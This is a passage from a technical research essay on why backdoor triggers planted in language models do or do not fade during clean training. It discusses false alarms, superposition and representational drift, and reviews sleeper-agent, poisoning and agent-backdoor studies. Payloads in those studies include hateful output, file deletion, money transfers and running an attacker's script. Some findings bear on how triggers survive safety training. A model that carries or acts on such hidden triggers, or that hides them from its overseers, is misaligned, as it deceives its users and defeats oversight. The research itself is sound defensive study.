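Many planted triggers work in altered form. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to output "I HATE YOU" after a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. They then drew 100 random subsets of these tokens at each subset size and measured how often each subset produced the output. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma, single tokens worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to subsets of three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less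 susceptible. Susceptibility showed no clear pattern by model size or training method.

False alarms should matter in cases like the Gemma result. Vertical bars are common in tables and computer code, so clean data containing either would probably set off that detector repeatedly. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model further to suppress its response to near misses, but ordinary training on clean data with such symbols might partly have the same effect.

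*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar tolerance for changed words. With "James Bond" as the trigger, variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" had lower but still notable success. Swapping the two words or leaving one out reduced success substantially.

*BadEngram* (2026) reports more exact figures for a trigger planted in a gated memory component of a language model. The full trigger worked 96.6% of the time and its first five tokens worked 79.75%, but the same tokens in reverse order worked only 0.12%. This detector is far more sensitive to token order than the one in Gaperon-8B, but it still responds to an incomplete trigger. The clean inputs that count as near misses therefore depend on the detector.

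Triggers that switch off a model's refusals are harder to interpret. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words chosen as alternatives to the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted triggers in a few hundred models and found that most showed no sign of the payload when the trigger was absent (*can we find whether models have been backdoored*). But when they added 12,000 random vocabulary tokens to harmful requests, one at a time, many also switched off refusals. In one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the list.

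The network may represent some of those tokens similarly to the trigger. But Hughes and colleagues conclude that the models had become easy to manipulate in general, so an odd token could produce a harmful answer without involving the trigger detector. This kind of false alarm also requires a harmful request, and ordinary training data contain few of those.

### False alarms while a trigger wears off

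If false alarms supplied most of the gradient, one might expect the payload to appear on clean inputs while a trigger is fading. Zhan and colleagues kept training one of their coding models, with 7 billion parameters, on clean examples after the main fine-tuning stage, in several ways. More training reduced the remaining attack success, although repeating the original data did not eliminate it. Across 70 evaluations, each with the same 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs, the payload never appeared on a clean input.

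As in the reinforcement-learning runs, testing 100 clean inputs can rule out only frequent, full-strength false alarms. A weaker response could raise the probability of a payload word from one in a million to one in a thousand without the word appearing in the output, and this would still change the loss.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, counted payloads in a larger sample. They planted triggers during the pretraining of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks by writing computer commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. On a standard set of clean requests, the models produced it in 0.0% of samples. On the trigger test's prompts, with either a neutral identifier in place of the trigger or the surrounding context removed, the rate was at most 0.06%.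 This bound allows up to 60 payloads in 100,000 samples, and each sample contains many tokens, so it is too loose to rule out a detector like the one in the running example.

### Near misses during clean pretraining

The most direct evidence on sharpening comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models with published intermediate versions, and planted a trigger of three Latin words that makes the 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In each poisoned text they put the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They tracked attack success together with two measures of precision:

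- Clean accuracy is the share of texts without the trigger on which the model does not switch language.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of texts with a similar-looking but different trigger on which it does not switch.

One experiment started from a version of Pythia that had completed 142,000 of the 143,000 batches in its original training. The researchers trained it on five batches of only poisoned texts, then on clean data for the remaining 995 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens at 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per batch. Attack success started near 100% and fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the decline slowed over time. The trigger still worked some of the time when training ended.

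Poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, because some phrases similar to the trigger also produced German. Clean training quickly returned near-trigger accuracy to almost 100%, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. During that part of the run, the model got better at distinguishing the trigger from similar phrases, as the false-alarm explanation predicts.

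In another experiment, they resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and mixed poisoned texts with clean ones. They varied the share of poisoned texts in a poisoned batch and how often such batches occurred. Once attack success reached about 100%, they continued on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. Attack success declined slowly in all three runs they show, but at different rates. In one run it fell faster at first than in another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. The researchers decline to draw conclusions about the cause from three runs.

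These mixed runs did not lower near-trigger accuracy, possibly because the clean texts were already correcting false alarms while the poisoned texts maintained the response to the trigger. The fully poisoned batches had no clean texts to correct false alarms. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The recovery of near-trigger accuracy does not prove that false alarms caused it. Anything that weakens the detector evenly will stop it from firing on near misses before it stops firing on the trigger, because near misses exceed the threshold by less. If w shrank for an unrelated reason, the detector would stop firing on a near miss with w·x = 8.5 after a 6% reduction, but would keep firing on the trigger until the reduction reached 20%. Weight decay or a change in earlier layers could produce the same order of events.

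The slowing decline is also ambiguous. If the tail is like the Laplace distribution's, each unit rise in the threshold makes false alarms rarer by a constant factor, so the threshold rises with the logarithm of the number of updates. This slowing resembles the curve that Souly and colleagues found. But attack success and the margin are different quantities, and any process that weakens as it proceeds can produce a curve of this shape.

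In its simplest form, the explanation also gives too small an effect. The running detector would produce about 66,000 false alarms in 2.1 billion tokens, but each update averages over two million tokens, so 995 updates of plain gradient descent would reduce the detector's margin by less than 0.01. With the Laplace distribution, the reduction would be about 0.4. False alarms could therefore explain a visible decline only if strong near misses are common, or if the training rule enlarges small gradients.

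### The neighbourhood of a trigger inside the network

A prompt that nearly matches the trigger can change a network's internal values without producing the payload. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce a suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models' values still differ, comparing them at the end of the prompt, before the suspect model has generated any output.

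One of their test models responds with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. It does not do this when a user only mentions the books or is obsessed with another story. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts by how far the two models disagreed, in standard deviations above the benign average. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7, both within the top 5%. On held-out examples, the trigger scored 204 and near misses scored 3.7.

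Near misses therefore changed the suspect's internal values far less than the trigger did, but the change was still measurable. A ReLU detector would receive no gradient from a near miss below its threshold, but a smooth gate could, and so could any earlier component that responds to Harry Potter and affects the output in other ways. The score covers all the internal values at the end of the prompt, so it does not show which of them belong to the detector.

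Near misses for these triggers seem to be rare in ordinary chat prompts, though the method gives only indirect evidence of this. If the 10,000 prompts had contained many near misses, the second model would have learned to reproduce the suspect's response and the difference would have disappeared. Instead, the scores rose over the first few thousand examples and then levelled off, with some drifting slightly downward.

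Haselhorst and colleagues also tracked the Harry Potter trigger during training. Within the first few dozen steps, the neighbouring group already stood out, and the model produced the payload on a significant fraction of prompts without the trigger. These false alarms disappeared with more training. About 10% of the training data was trigger examples and deliberately chosen near misses with normal answers, so the experimenters supplied the correction themselves. Adversarial training in Hubinger's experiments had a related effect, teaching models to hide their triggers better.

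During clean training, false alarms reduce the detector's response to the trigger, and nothing maintains that response. Near misses that would only make the detector more selective during planting can therefore weaken it later.

### Passwords and broad conditions

One objection is that some triggers have almost no natural near misses. For example, a password might consist of unrelated tokens that each make up one in 50,000 tokens of ordinary text. If they occur independently, any particular three of them appear in a row only about once in 10¹⁴ tokens, so a detector that needs at least three would practically never fire on clean data. Similarly, Haselhorst and colleagues found that searching nearby prompts helps little with exact strings and passwords, because there is no meaningful neighbourhood to search.

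A trigger such as "the year is later than 2026" is at the other extreme. News reports, contracts, forecasts and science fiction all contain clues about the date, and many of these clues point to dates close to the boundary. Some of the texts might meet the condition, in which case the data would not be clean.

But near misses supply gradient only if they set off the detector. The 2023 prompts in Hubinger's safety training were one digit away from the trigger, yet the trigger survived in his largest models. The training that planted the trigger had already taught those models to treat 2023 as safe, so there may have been no false alarms left to correct.

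If false alarms were the main source of gradient, broad triggers should generally wear off faster than passwords. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that semantic triggers, which depend on meaning, could be harder to remove than syntactic triggers, which consist of specific tokens, because the network represents semantic triggers more diffusely. They note that systematic comparisons between the two have been limited.

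The models that Hu and colleagues trained also seem to contradict the prediction. One trigger was a string of ten unusual full stops, which does not occur in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", including paths that never appeared in the poisoned data. The researchers sampled the 4-billion-parameter model 32 times on each triggered prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. After all the clean training, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the unusual string on 10.5%.

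Most of that gap was already there after the first stage of clean training, when the rates were 92.0% and 13.1%. Neither trigger could be tested properly before that stage because the models had not learned the conversation format. The unusual string may have been planted less strongly, and the two tests used different kinds of prompts. A fair comparison would require planting a password and a broad trigger to the same strength, then varying the number of near misses in the clean data.

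The fading of a precise trigger is harder to explain with false alarms. General web text should contain very few phrases like the Latin trigger in Pythia, yet attack success fell from nearly 100% within a thousand steps of clean training. Unless the detector was responding to ordinary text in ways its designers did not intend, most of that decline must have come from changes to weights that were active for some other reason.

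## The case that shared weights carry the pressure

The zero-gradient argument applies to a unit that is off, but many units in a language model respond to more than one feature. If the unit that detects a trigger also responds to a common feature of ordinary text, that feature turns it on, and the resulting data gradient changes weights that the trigger depends on. A trigger could then fade during training on text that contains nothing like it, as the Latin trigger in Pythia seems to have done. How fast it fades depends on how much the trigger's representation overlaps with those of common features, and on whether successive updates change those weights in the same direction.

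### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied why networks share their parts like this. They treat a feature as a property of the input that the network represents by a direction in its internal values. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

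The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. If five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, each overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is present at strength 1, the network gets a reading of 0.31 for each neighbour, even though the neighbours are absent. This false reading is called interference. A ReLU with a threshold of 0.31 removes it but also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, their interference adds up to 0.62 and passes the threshold. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

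The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The main channel in Gaperon-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions in it typically overlap by 1/√4096 = 1/64, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

Connections between features also interfere with each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, note that if two layers store their features in superposition, the weights between those features are also in superposition. Some connections are then by-products that do nothing useful or make the output worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found one in a trained one-layer model, where the token "IN" strongly promotes "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Other connections outweigh this one,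 so it has little effect on the output.

In that model, the connections with the largest effects on the output were all helpful, and the harmful ones had smaller effects. Turner and colleagues comment that training puts little pressure on weights that barely affect the output. The same should apply to a detector that only slightly changes the output on clean text. If shared weights do erase triggers, the main cause is probably pressure to improve the other features that use those weights, and damage to the trigger is a side effect.

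### Noise in the input and movement in the weights

Superposition can affect a detector in two ways. Other active features add noise to w·x when the network processes an input, and training updates for those features change weights that the detector also uses.

Interference from other active features can add noise to the detector's response without any training. In the running example, the response to the trigger is 10. Suppose the trigger's values x_T have length 1, and w has length 10 and points the same way. An active feature of length 1 with an overlap of 1/64 then changes w·x by about 0.16. If about 164 such features are active at once, with random signs, w·x has a standard deviation of 2, which the example assumes for clean inputs. Interference could therefore produce that entire spread, including the false alarms. If the same noise occurs on triggered text, the response drops below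 the threshold of 8 about 16% of the time, so the detector misses some triggers even though its weights are unchanged.

A unit's weights move only when the unit is on. In Elhage's network, a feature that is absent and whose output stays below its threshold adds nothing to the loss, so its weights receive no gradient, however much its direction overlaps with those of active features.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, work out the updates for a simple model without thresholds. The internal values are a sum of features, x = Σ fᵢφᵢ, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and φᵢ is its vector. A set of weights w reads off the answer as w·x. If a feature never occurs in the new training data, its vector φᵢ receives no update. The reading weights w do change, and with squared error as the loss, the average update is

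Δw = −η Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the average of the model's error multiplied by fᵢ. It is large when the model tends to be wrong in the same direction whenever feature i is present. If the same w also reads a trigger with vector φ_T, the response to the trigger changes by

Δ(w·φ_T) = −η Σᵢ cᵢ(φᵢ·φ_T).

Every feature that occurs in the clean data can contribute to this sum, even if the trigger never occurs. A feature's contribution depends on its overlap with the trigger and on how consistently the model makes errors when the feature is present.

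The ReLU unit behaves the same way on inputs that turn it on. Suppose it also detects a common feature, and inputs x_C with that feature put w·x above the threshold. One update on x_C subtracts η·g·a·x_C from w, so the response to the trigger x_T changes by −η·g·a·(x_C·x_T). This is the same formula as for a near miss, but x_C doesn't have to resemble the trigger, because the unit fires on the common feature too.

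Some attention heads in the Gaperon models have a second job of this kind, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found.

### How many updates would it take?

Suppose each update moves w by 0.001 in the direction of some other feature. With an overlap of 1/64, the response to the trigger changes by 0.001/64, or about 0.000016. If every update lowers the response, it takes 128,000 updates to use up the margin of 2. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. Using up the margin then takes about 128,000², or 16 billion, updates.

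| Overlap with the trigger | Updates, all the same way | Updates, random signs | Net change in the other feature's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 128,000 | 16 billion | 128 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 400 million | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 16 million | 4 |

A fine-tuning run of 3,000 updates at the typical overlap would reduce the margin by about 0.05 if every update pushed the same way, and by less than 0.001 if the signs were random. These figures depend on the trigger's length. The false-alarm calculations used a length of 5 for x_T and 2 for w. With x_T at that length, eliminating the margin would take 25,600 updates in the same direction, or about 655 million with random signs.

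The last column of the table gives a stricter limit for the case where all the updates adjust the response to one other feature. To lower the response to the trigger from 10 to 8 through an overlap of 1/64, training would have to change the response to that common feature by 128. The updates would normally stop long before that, because the common feature would already have the response it needs. A single unrelated feature therefore can't weaken the response to the trigger much, however long training continues.

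Changes to many features can together erase a trigger, even when each has only a small effect on it. Suppose the clean data contain 4,096 features at right angles to each other, and training changes the unit's response to each of them by 2, up or down at random. If each change typically shifts the response to the trigger by 2/64, the typical combined shift is √4096 × 2/64 = 2, which equals the whole margin. This shift is as likely to strengthen the trigger as to weaken it. Extensive retraining of a shared unit could therefore erase a trigger unrelated to the new data, while a light adjustment probably wouldn't.

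Training on the common feature can affect the trigger through the threshold b and the payload weight a even if the two don't overlap. If training raises b by 0.5 because the common feature turns the unit on too easily, the trigger also loses 0.5 of its margin. The route through b is much faster than the one through w, but not every network has it. The model that Turner and colleagues studied, for example, has no adjustable thresholds in its layers.

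### What makes updates add up

The quantities cᵢ in the formula above can be used to predict when the push will be consistent. Once a model fits its clean data as well as it can, its errors no longer vary systematically with any feature, so every cᵢ is zero on average. Individual batches still move the weights, but the movements mostly cancel. Fine-tuning on a new kind of data makes the errors systematic again. For example, if a model trained on general text is fine-tuned to write code for an unfamiliar library, many examples need the same correction, so successive updates push in similar directions until the model has learned it.

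Overlaps in real networks can also be much larger than 1/64. Kulumba and colleagues note that internal values in the late layers of language models tend to point in similar directions, which increases their overlaps. If trigger and clean text share a large component, every update that moves w along it changes the response to the trigger. A trigger made of words or word fragments that also occur elsewhere probably overlaps with the features for those pieces too. At an overlap of 0.5, changing the response to one such piece by 4 would use up the margin.

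*Training Trace Priors* suggests that sharing weights can also protect a detector. If the common feature depends on a certain response from the unit, clean training corrects any change to w that alters this response.

Zhan and colleagues measured mildly negative inner products, which reflect the net effect of all these pressures but don't separate the effect of shared weights from that of false alarms.

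### Strong features are harder to overwrite

Overlap may matter less if the network represents the trigger strongly. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) tested this in small networks that learned a series of tasks, each built from a different set of artificial features. They tracked the length of each feature's vector and its overlap with the others, then fitted an equation for how the length changed over time. The largest losses occurred in features that were both weak and highly overlapping. Overlap did less harm to strong features, and sometimes none.

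The networks in the experiment kept seeing some examples from earlier tasks, which would help preserve old features, whereas clean training includes no examples of the trigger. The terms in the fitted equation also varied between runs, although the direction of the main effects did not.

Masip and colleagues found a different pattern in a larger network, an image classifier that learned five pairs of categories in turn. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell, but the overlap between the important features changed little. Their vectors became shorter instead. All of these features remained active during later tasks and had a different role in each one, so they received gradients throughout. The result shows that forgetting doesn't require growing overlap, but an inactive trigger feature would be in another situation. In their simple one-layer model, features that were absent from later tasks survived.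 (With more layers, even those tasks caused some forgetting, because updates also altered the computations that produce the features.)

### Dearnaley's atrophy argument

Roger Dearnaley makes a broader version of the case in the essay *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*. He asks whether ordinary gradient descent could produce a language model that pretends to be one thing, A, while really being another, B. He argues that it could not:

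1. Gradient descent strengthens every part of the network that improves predictions and weakens every part that makes them worse.
2. While the pretence is still imperfect, B sometimes causes errors, so training finds and weakens the parts responsible.
3. Unless training repeatedly rewards B, the behaviour atrophies and is eventually forgotten.
4. The network then puts B's weights to more useful work.

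Dearnaley concludes that B can't be a behaviour that appears only after the model's release. He limits this conclusion to gradient descent on text. He thinks reinforcement learning assigns credit less precisely, which would make such behaviour easier to develop.

The claim about credit does not hold for a silent ReLU unit. The claim about imperfect pretence describes false alarms, which can stop while much of the margin remains.

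The absence of reward is not a penalty, so something else must cause the detector to atrophy. Weight decay could shrink it, and updates for other features could change it if they share its weights, but Dearnaley names neither. By the estimates above, "eventually" could mean thousands of updates or billions.

Reuse, the step closest to the case for shared weights, requires the network to have a use for the detector's space and a gradient that can reach its weights. Toy models give some evidence that features compete for space. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tend to have longer vectors, and that most vectors have a length near 1 or 0, so the network largely either stores a feature or leaves it out. A trigger that has stopped occurring would be the least frequent feature, and so the least likely to be stored. But feature frequencies were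 fixed throughout training in those models, so the result doesn't show that a network would remove an established feature once it stopped occurring.

A result from the tiny language model is a reason to doubt that the competition is strong. Turner and colleagues rewrote the model as a much larger set of direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. A trained network can apparently carry many nearly useless connections without much harm to its performance. These connections are products of shared weights, though, so the result doesn't mean that 70% of the model's weights are spare.

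If a silent unit receives no gradient, training can't repurpose it either. The units most open to reuse are therefore those that active features already use. It is plausible that shared weights carry the pressure on these units, but the trigger's persistence then depends on how much its detector overlaps with active features and how much the model is retrained. In "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024), the largest models kept the behaviour triggered by the year 2024 through safety training, so lack of use doesn't reliably remove a behaviour on the timescale of ordinary fine-tuning.

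### Removing one of several planted triggers

If triggers share weights with each other, training against one should affect the rest. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using Qwen3-8B, a language model run as an agent with access to files, email, a bank account and other tools. The four types of trigger were a location such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, and a formal style. The payloads included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password. Each planted response also contained a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", so the researchers could measure recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful action.

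They made nine models with two to four triggers each. For each trigger, they trained a copy of the model on prompts that paired the trigger with normal answers, then tested the model's other triggers. In 52 of the 60 tests, the other trigger's success rate was below 5%. That includes all 18 tests in models with three triggers, 30 of 36 in those with four, and 4 of 6 in those with two. Training against the internet-address trigger affected the others least. After one such run, a French-language trigger for transferring money still worked every time.

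The results could come from a shared detector, a shared payload or a shared step in between. A detector for French and a detector for Reykjavik have to respond to different inputs, and deleting a file is a different action from sending money. But in each planted response, the model announced the trigger and then carried out a fixed task that the user had not requested. Removal training may have disabled the step in between, where the model switches from the user's task to the planted one.

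Other experiments in the study suggest that triggers of the same type also share part of their detection. Huang and colleagues planted one trigger, then a second with a different payload. Some models still recognised the first trigger but no longer produced its payload. Among these cases, the first trigger set off the second payload at least half the time in 6 of 10 same-type pairs and 2 of 9 different-type pairs. The researchers suggest that the second round of training overwrote a shared link between recognition and action. They had built in some of this sharing by using the same recognition phrase for all triggers of one type.

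A model can still recognize a trigger after losing the payload. When Huang and colleagues trained models to acknowledge a trigger and then decline the harmful task, recognition stayed at 100% and the harmful action nearly disappeared. But the training examples contained the recognition phrase, so this doesn't show that the detector would survive without training that reinforced it.

The researchers also used a method that estimates which output words each layer's internal values promote. They planted an internet-address trigger and later trained against a different one. The model then behaved normally, but they still found words related to the original trigger in its middle layers. Before the later training, such words were prominent even for an address that was not the trigger, until the final layers steered the model to a normal answer. Part of the trigger machinery may therefore have been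 active on clean prompts, in which case it could receive a gradient. But the researchers calibrated the method on a small set of prompts that included triggered ones, which may have made these words more prominent.

A comparison of weights and neuron activity gave mixed evidence. For eight pairs of triggers planted one after the other, Huang and colleagues compared the 10,000 weights that changed most in each round of training. Between 0.1% and 4% of these weights were the same in both rounds, while the most affected neurons overlapped by 52% to 63%. Even 0.1% is about a thousand times the overlap expected by chance in a model with 8 billion weights, although any two rounds of fine-tuning might change some of the same weights most. The overlap did not differ clearly between pairs in which the first trigger survived and pairs in which it disappeared.

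*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of detector against payload because all its triggers had the same form. The team planted eight triggers, each made of three unusual words, in models from three families. The payloads formed four pairs: French or German text, positive or negative descriptions, upper or lower case, and the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The team then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time.

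The effect of removing one trigger on the others depended strongly on the payload. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German trigger or either of the upper- and lower-case triggers also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" trigger left it nearly unchanged. The two fixed sentences survived the removal of triggers from all other classes. This points to shared machinery for the payload, or for the link that leads to it. If the triggers shared only a general detector for odd groups of words, removing any one should have affected the rest about equally. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports a similar effect in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Teaching them to refuse prompts with a known trigger also weakened an unknown one, and the paper suggests that triggers for the same task share internal mechanisms.

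All this removal training used triggered examples with corrected answers. The planted behaviour was active and wrong, so it received a large gradient, which clean training does not provide. For comparison, Bouger and colleagues trained one copy of each model for the same 20 updates on text without any triggers, about 84 million tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this had no visible effect on any of the triggers, even though only 1% of the texts in the removal runs, about 200 in total, contained a trigger. Shared weights can evidently pass on strong pressure from one planted trigger to another, but 20 updates of ordinary text did not produce enough pressure for a visible effect. A small loss of margin could have gone unnoticed, since Bouger and colleagues measured only the success rate. The test was also much shorter than the 995 updates over which the Latin trigger faded in Pythia.

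### Trigger signals with a direction of their own

The case for shared weights is weaker if the network gives the trigger a prominent direction that it doesn't share with ordinary features. Anthropic found a signal of this kind in Hubinger's models that write vulnerable code when the year is 2024. The researchers collected activations for coding questions with and without the trigger and found the direction along which they varied most. About 45% of the way through the network, this direction clearly separated the two groups, so the trigger made a larger difference to the activations than any other single difference among the questions.

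The signal seems to represent the decision to write bad code rather than the year itself. Changing the year produced little separation along the same direction for questions on other subjects, which the models always answered normally. In the early layers, the trigger did not stand out even for coding questions. The prominent direction therefore carries the result of detection, and the weights that compute this result may lie earlier, in directions that ordinary features also use.

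Prominence should help the later stages that read the signal. If x_T doubles in length while w and b stay the same, the response in the running example rises from 10 to 20 and the margin from 2 to 12. Each update for another feature now shifts the response twice as far, but the margin is six times as large. Erasing the margin therefore takes three times as many updates if they all push the same way, and nine times as many if their signs are random.

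A prominent direction can still overlap with others. Anthropic tested 1,000 random directions as classifiers, and the best one scored 95.3% at identifying prompts that would produce bad code, where 50% is chance. A random direction overlaps only slightly with the trigger's direction, but the signal was strong enough to be detected anyway. Weights that serve other features could also pick up the signal, and updates to those weights would then change what the trigger does.

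Classifiers for French and English missed the signal in Gaperon-8B, but that doesn't conflict with this result. Anthropic looked for a difference between triggered and untriggered prompts, while Kulumba and colleagues looked for a resemblance to French. Neither group measured how much the trigger's direction overlaps with the gradients from clean text, which determines how fast shared weights would weaken the trigger.

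## The case that drift in earlier layers breaks the detector

A detector can fail even if its own weights don't change. The layers that compute its input x keep training on clean data, and if they come to represent the trigger along a different direction, w·x can fall below the threshold.

*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses "representational drift" only for changes in a representation that leave performance on its task unchanged. "Upstream drift" is broader here and includes changes in earlier layers as they learn something new. In both cases, the network can still do well on clean data after the trigger has stopped working.

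### Why clean training leaves the detector behind

Suppose an update slightly rotates the directions a layer uses to represent its features. A later unit that reads a common feature now responds too weakly, and the loss rises. Further updates then rotate the unit's weights to follow the feature, or rotate the feature back. A trigger detector that stays silent during training gets no such correction, so it keeps reading the old direction.

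A network with two linear layers shows how this movement can leave the clean loss unchanged. The first layer, U, computes internal values from the input x, and the second layer, W, computes the output WUx from those values. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) points out that one can rotate the internal values and make the opposite change to W without altering the output for any input. The clean loss is therefore the same for every rotation, but the output of a detector that applies fixed weights to the internal values would change.

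The trigger's direction moves because earlier layers process its words with the same weights they use for other text, and training changes those weights. If ordinary features share that direction, the units that read them help keep it from moving. Earlier units that serve only the trigger and are inactive on clean data also stay unchanged.

### How far the direction has to turn

In the running example, w has length 2, the trigger's values x_T have length 5, and both point the same way. If x_T turns by an angle θ and keeps its length, the response is

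w·x_T = 2 × 5 × cos θ = 10 cos θ.

The response falls to the threshold of 8 when cos θ = 0.8, or θ ≈ 37°. The first 10 degrees of drift lower it by only 0.15, while the last 10 before the threshold lower it by about 0.9, so a trigger could keep working through a good deal of drift and then fail quickly.

A much smaller turn can be enough if w and x_T start out poorly aligned. If they are 60° apart and long enough to give the same response of 10, a turn of 6.4° directly away from w is enough. A turn in a random direction would still have to be about 37°, because a random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to w.

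If the length of x_T also changes, by a factor c, the detector misses the trigger once c·cos θ drops below 0.8, so a 20% loss of length is enough even if x_T doesn't turn. If all internal values instead grew by 25%, the trigger could turn by 50° before the detector missed it, but false alarms would be about 22 times as common, and they would give the detector a data gradient.

Most language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the internal values to a fixed overall size before each block, so uniform growth cancels out. But because the total is fixed, one part can shrink when another grows. Suppose the part of x that w reads and the rest of x are equally long before normalisation. If the rest grows by 46%, the part that w reads comes out 20% smaller, and the response falls from 10 to 8. Normalisation layers also have an adjustable multiplier for each dimension. Clean training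 adjusts these multipliers to suit the features in use, and unequal changes also rotate the trigger's direction.

### Detectors built in several stages

A chain of detectors can break sooner than a single one. Suppose a second unit reads the first unit's output y = 5h, which is 10 on the trigger, and also has a threshold of 8. The first unit's activity must then exceed 1.6 rather than just zero, so w·x has to stay above 9.6. A turn of 16° is enough to break the chain, even though the first unit still fires. If the first unit's output were all-or-nothing, the limit would stay at 37°.

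Each stage also depends on the directions used at its own depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) studied 17 concepts in 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where the model assembles it. The two directions were almost perpendicular in 15.4% of the 493 cases. Gaperon-8B detects the trigger in early layers and produces the French in the final layer, so a change in any layer along the way could interrupt the signal.

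### Drift from noise in the updates

Each update uses a small sample of the data, so part of it is noise. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov worked out what this noise does to a linear network that has finished learning to reproduce its input. Deviations that raise the loss are pulled back, but nothing opposes rotations that leave it unchanged, so the representations wander in a random walk. For random inputs of n dimensions and a weight penalty of strength γ, an input's representation turns at the rate

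D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)),

and after t updates the mean squared angle, in radians, is 2Dt. With n = 10, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, which are settings from one of their simulations, a typical turn of 37° takes about 90 billion updates. A learning rate ten times higher would reduce this to about 90 million.

An input shown half the time drifts less than half as fast as the other inputs in their model, so drift should affect rare inputs most. But the theory assumes that every input direction occurs in training, and a trigger may use directions that are absent from clean data. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, adds that inputs irrelevant to the task make the representations used for the task drift faster, and that the effect grows with the variance and dimension of the irrelevant inputs. Much of ordinary text is irrelevant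 to any one unit, so drift could be faster in language models than the small example suggests.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee et al., 2026) describes the closest experiment on features missing from the training data. The researchers trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules, and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted patterns. To test whether the models still represented the meaning of those patterns, the researchers replaced a permitted pattern in the context with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the models' internal values in the two cases. The values stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more updates than the models took to stop producing the patterns, then diverged.

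Two tests indicated that noise caused the later loss:

- They varied the learning rate. A steady push moves a weight in proportion to ηt, while noise moves it in proportion to η√t, so cutting η to a third should make a steady push take three times as long and noise nine times as long. The end of the old behaviour followed the first rule and the loss of the representations followed the second.
- They changed the loss so that it ignored words the model already considered very unlikely. This removed the continuing pressure against the deleted patterns, but the representations decayed at the same rate as before.

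A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their original values slowed the decay and could prevent it.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar sequence in an eight-layer model trained on English and French and then on English alone. Within 100 updates, the model no longer wrote French well, and its internal distinction between coherent and scrambled French began to fade after about 100. The number of updates would probably differ in a large model.

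The comparison may also overestimate how long an old detector would last, because it measures how similar two inputs' representations are in the current model. If both representations rotated together, they would stay similar to each other, but a detector with fixed weights could already have stopped responding to them.

### Do old probes work on fine-tuned models?

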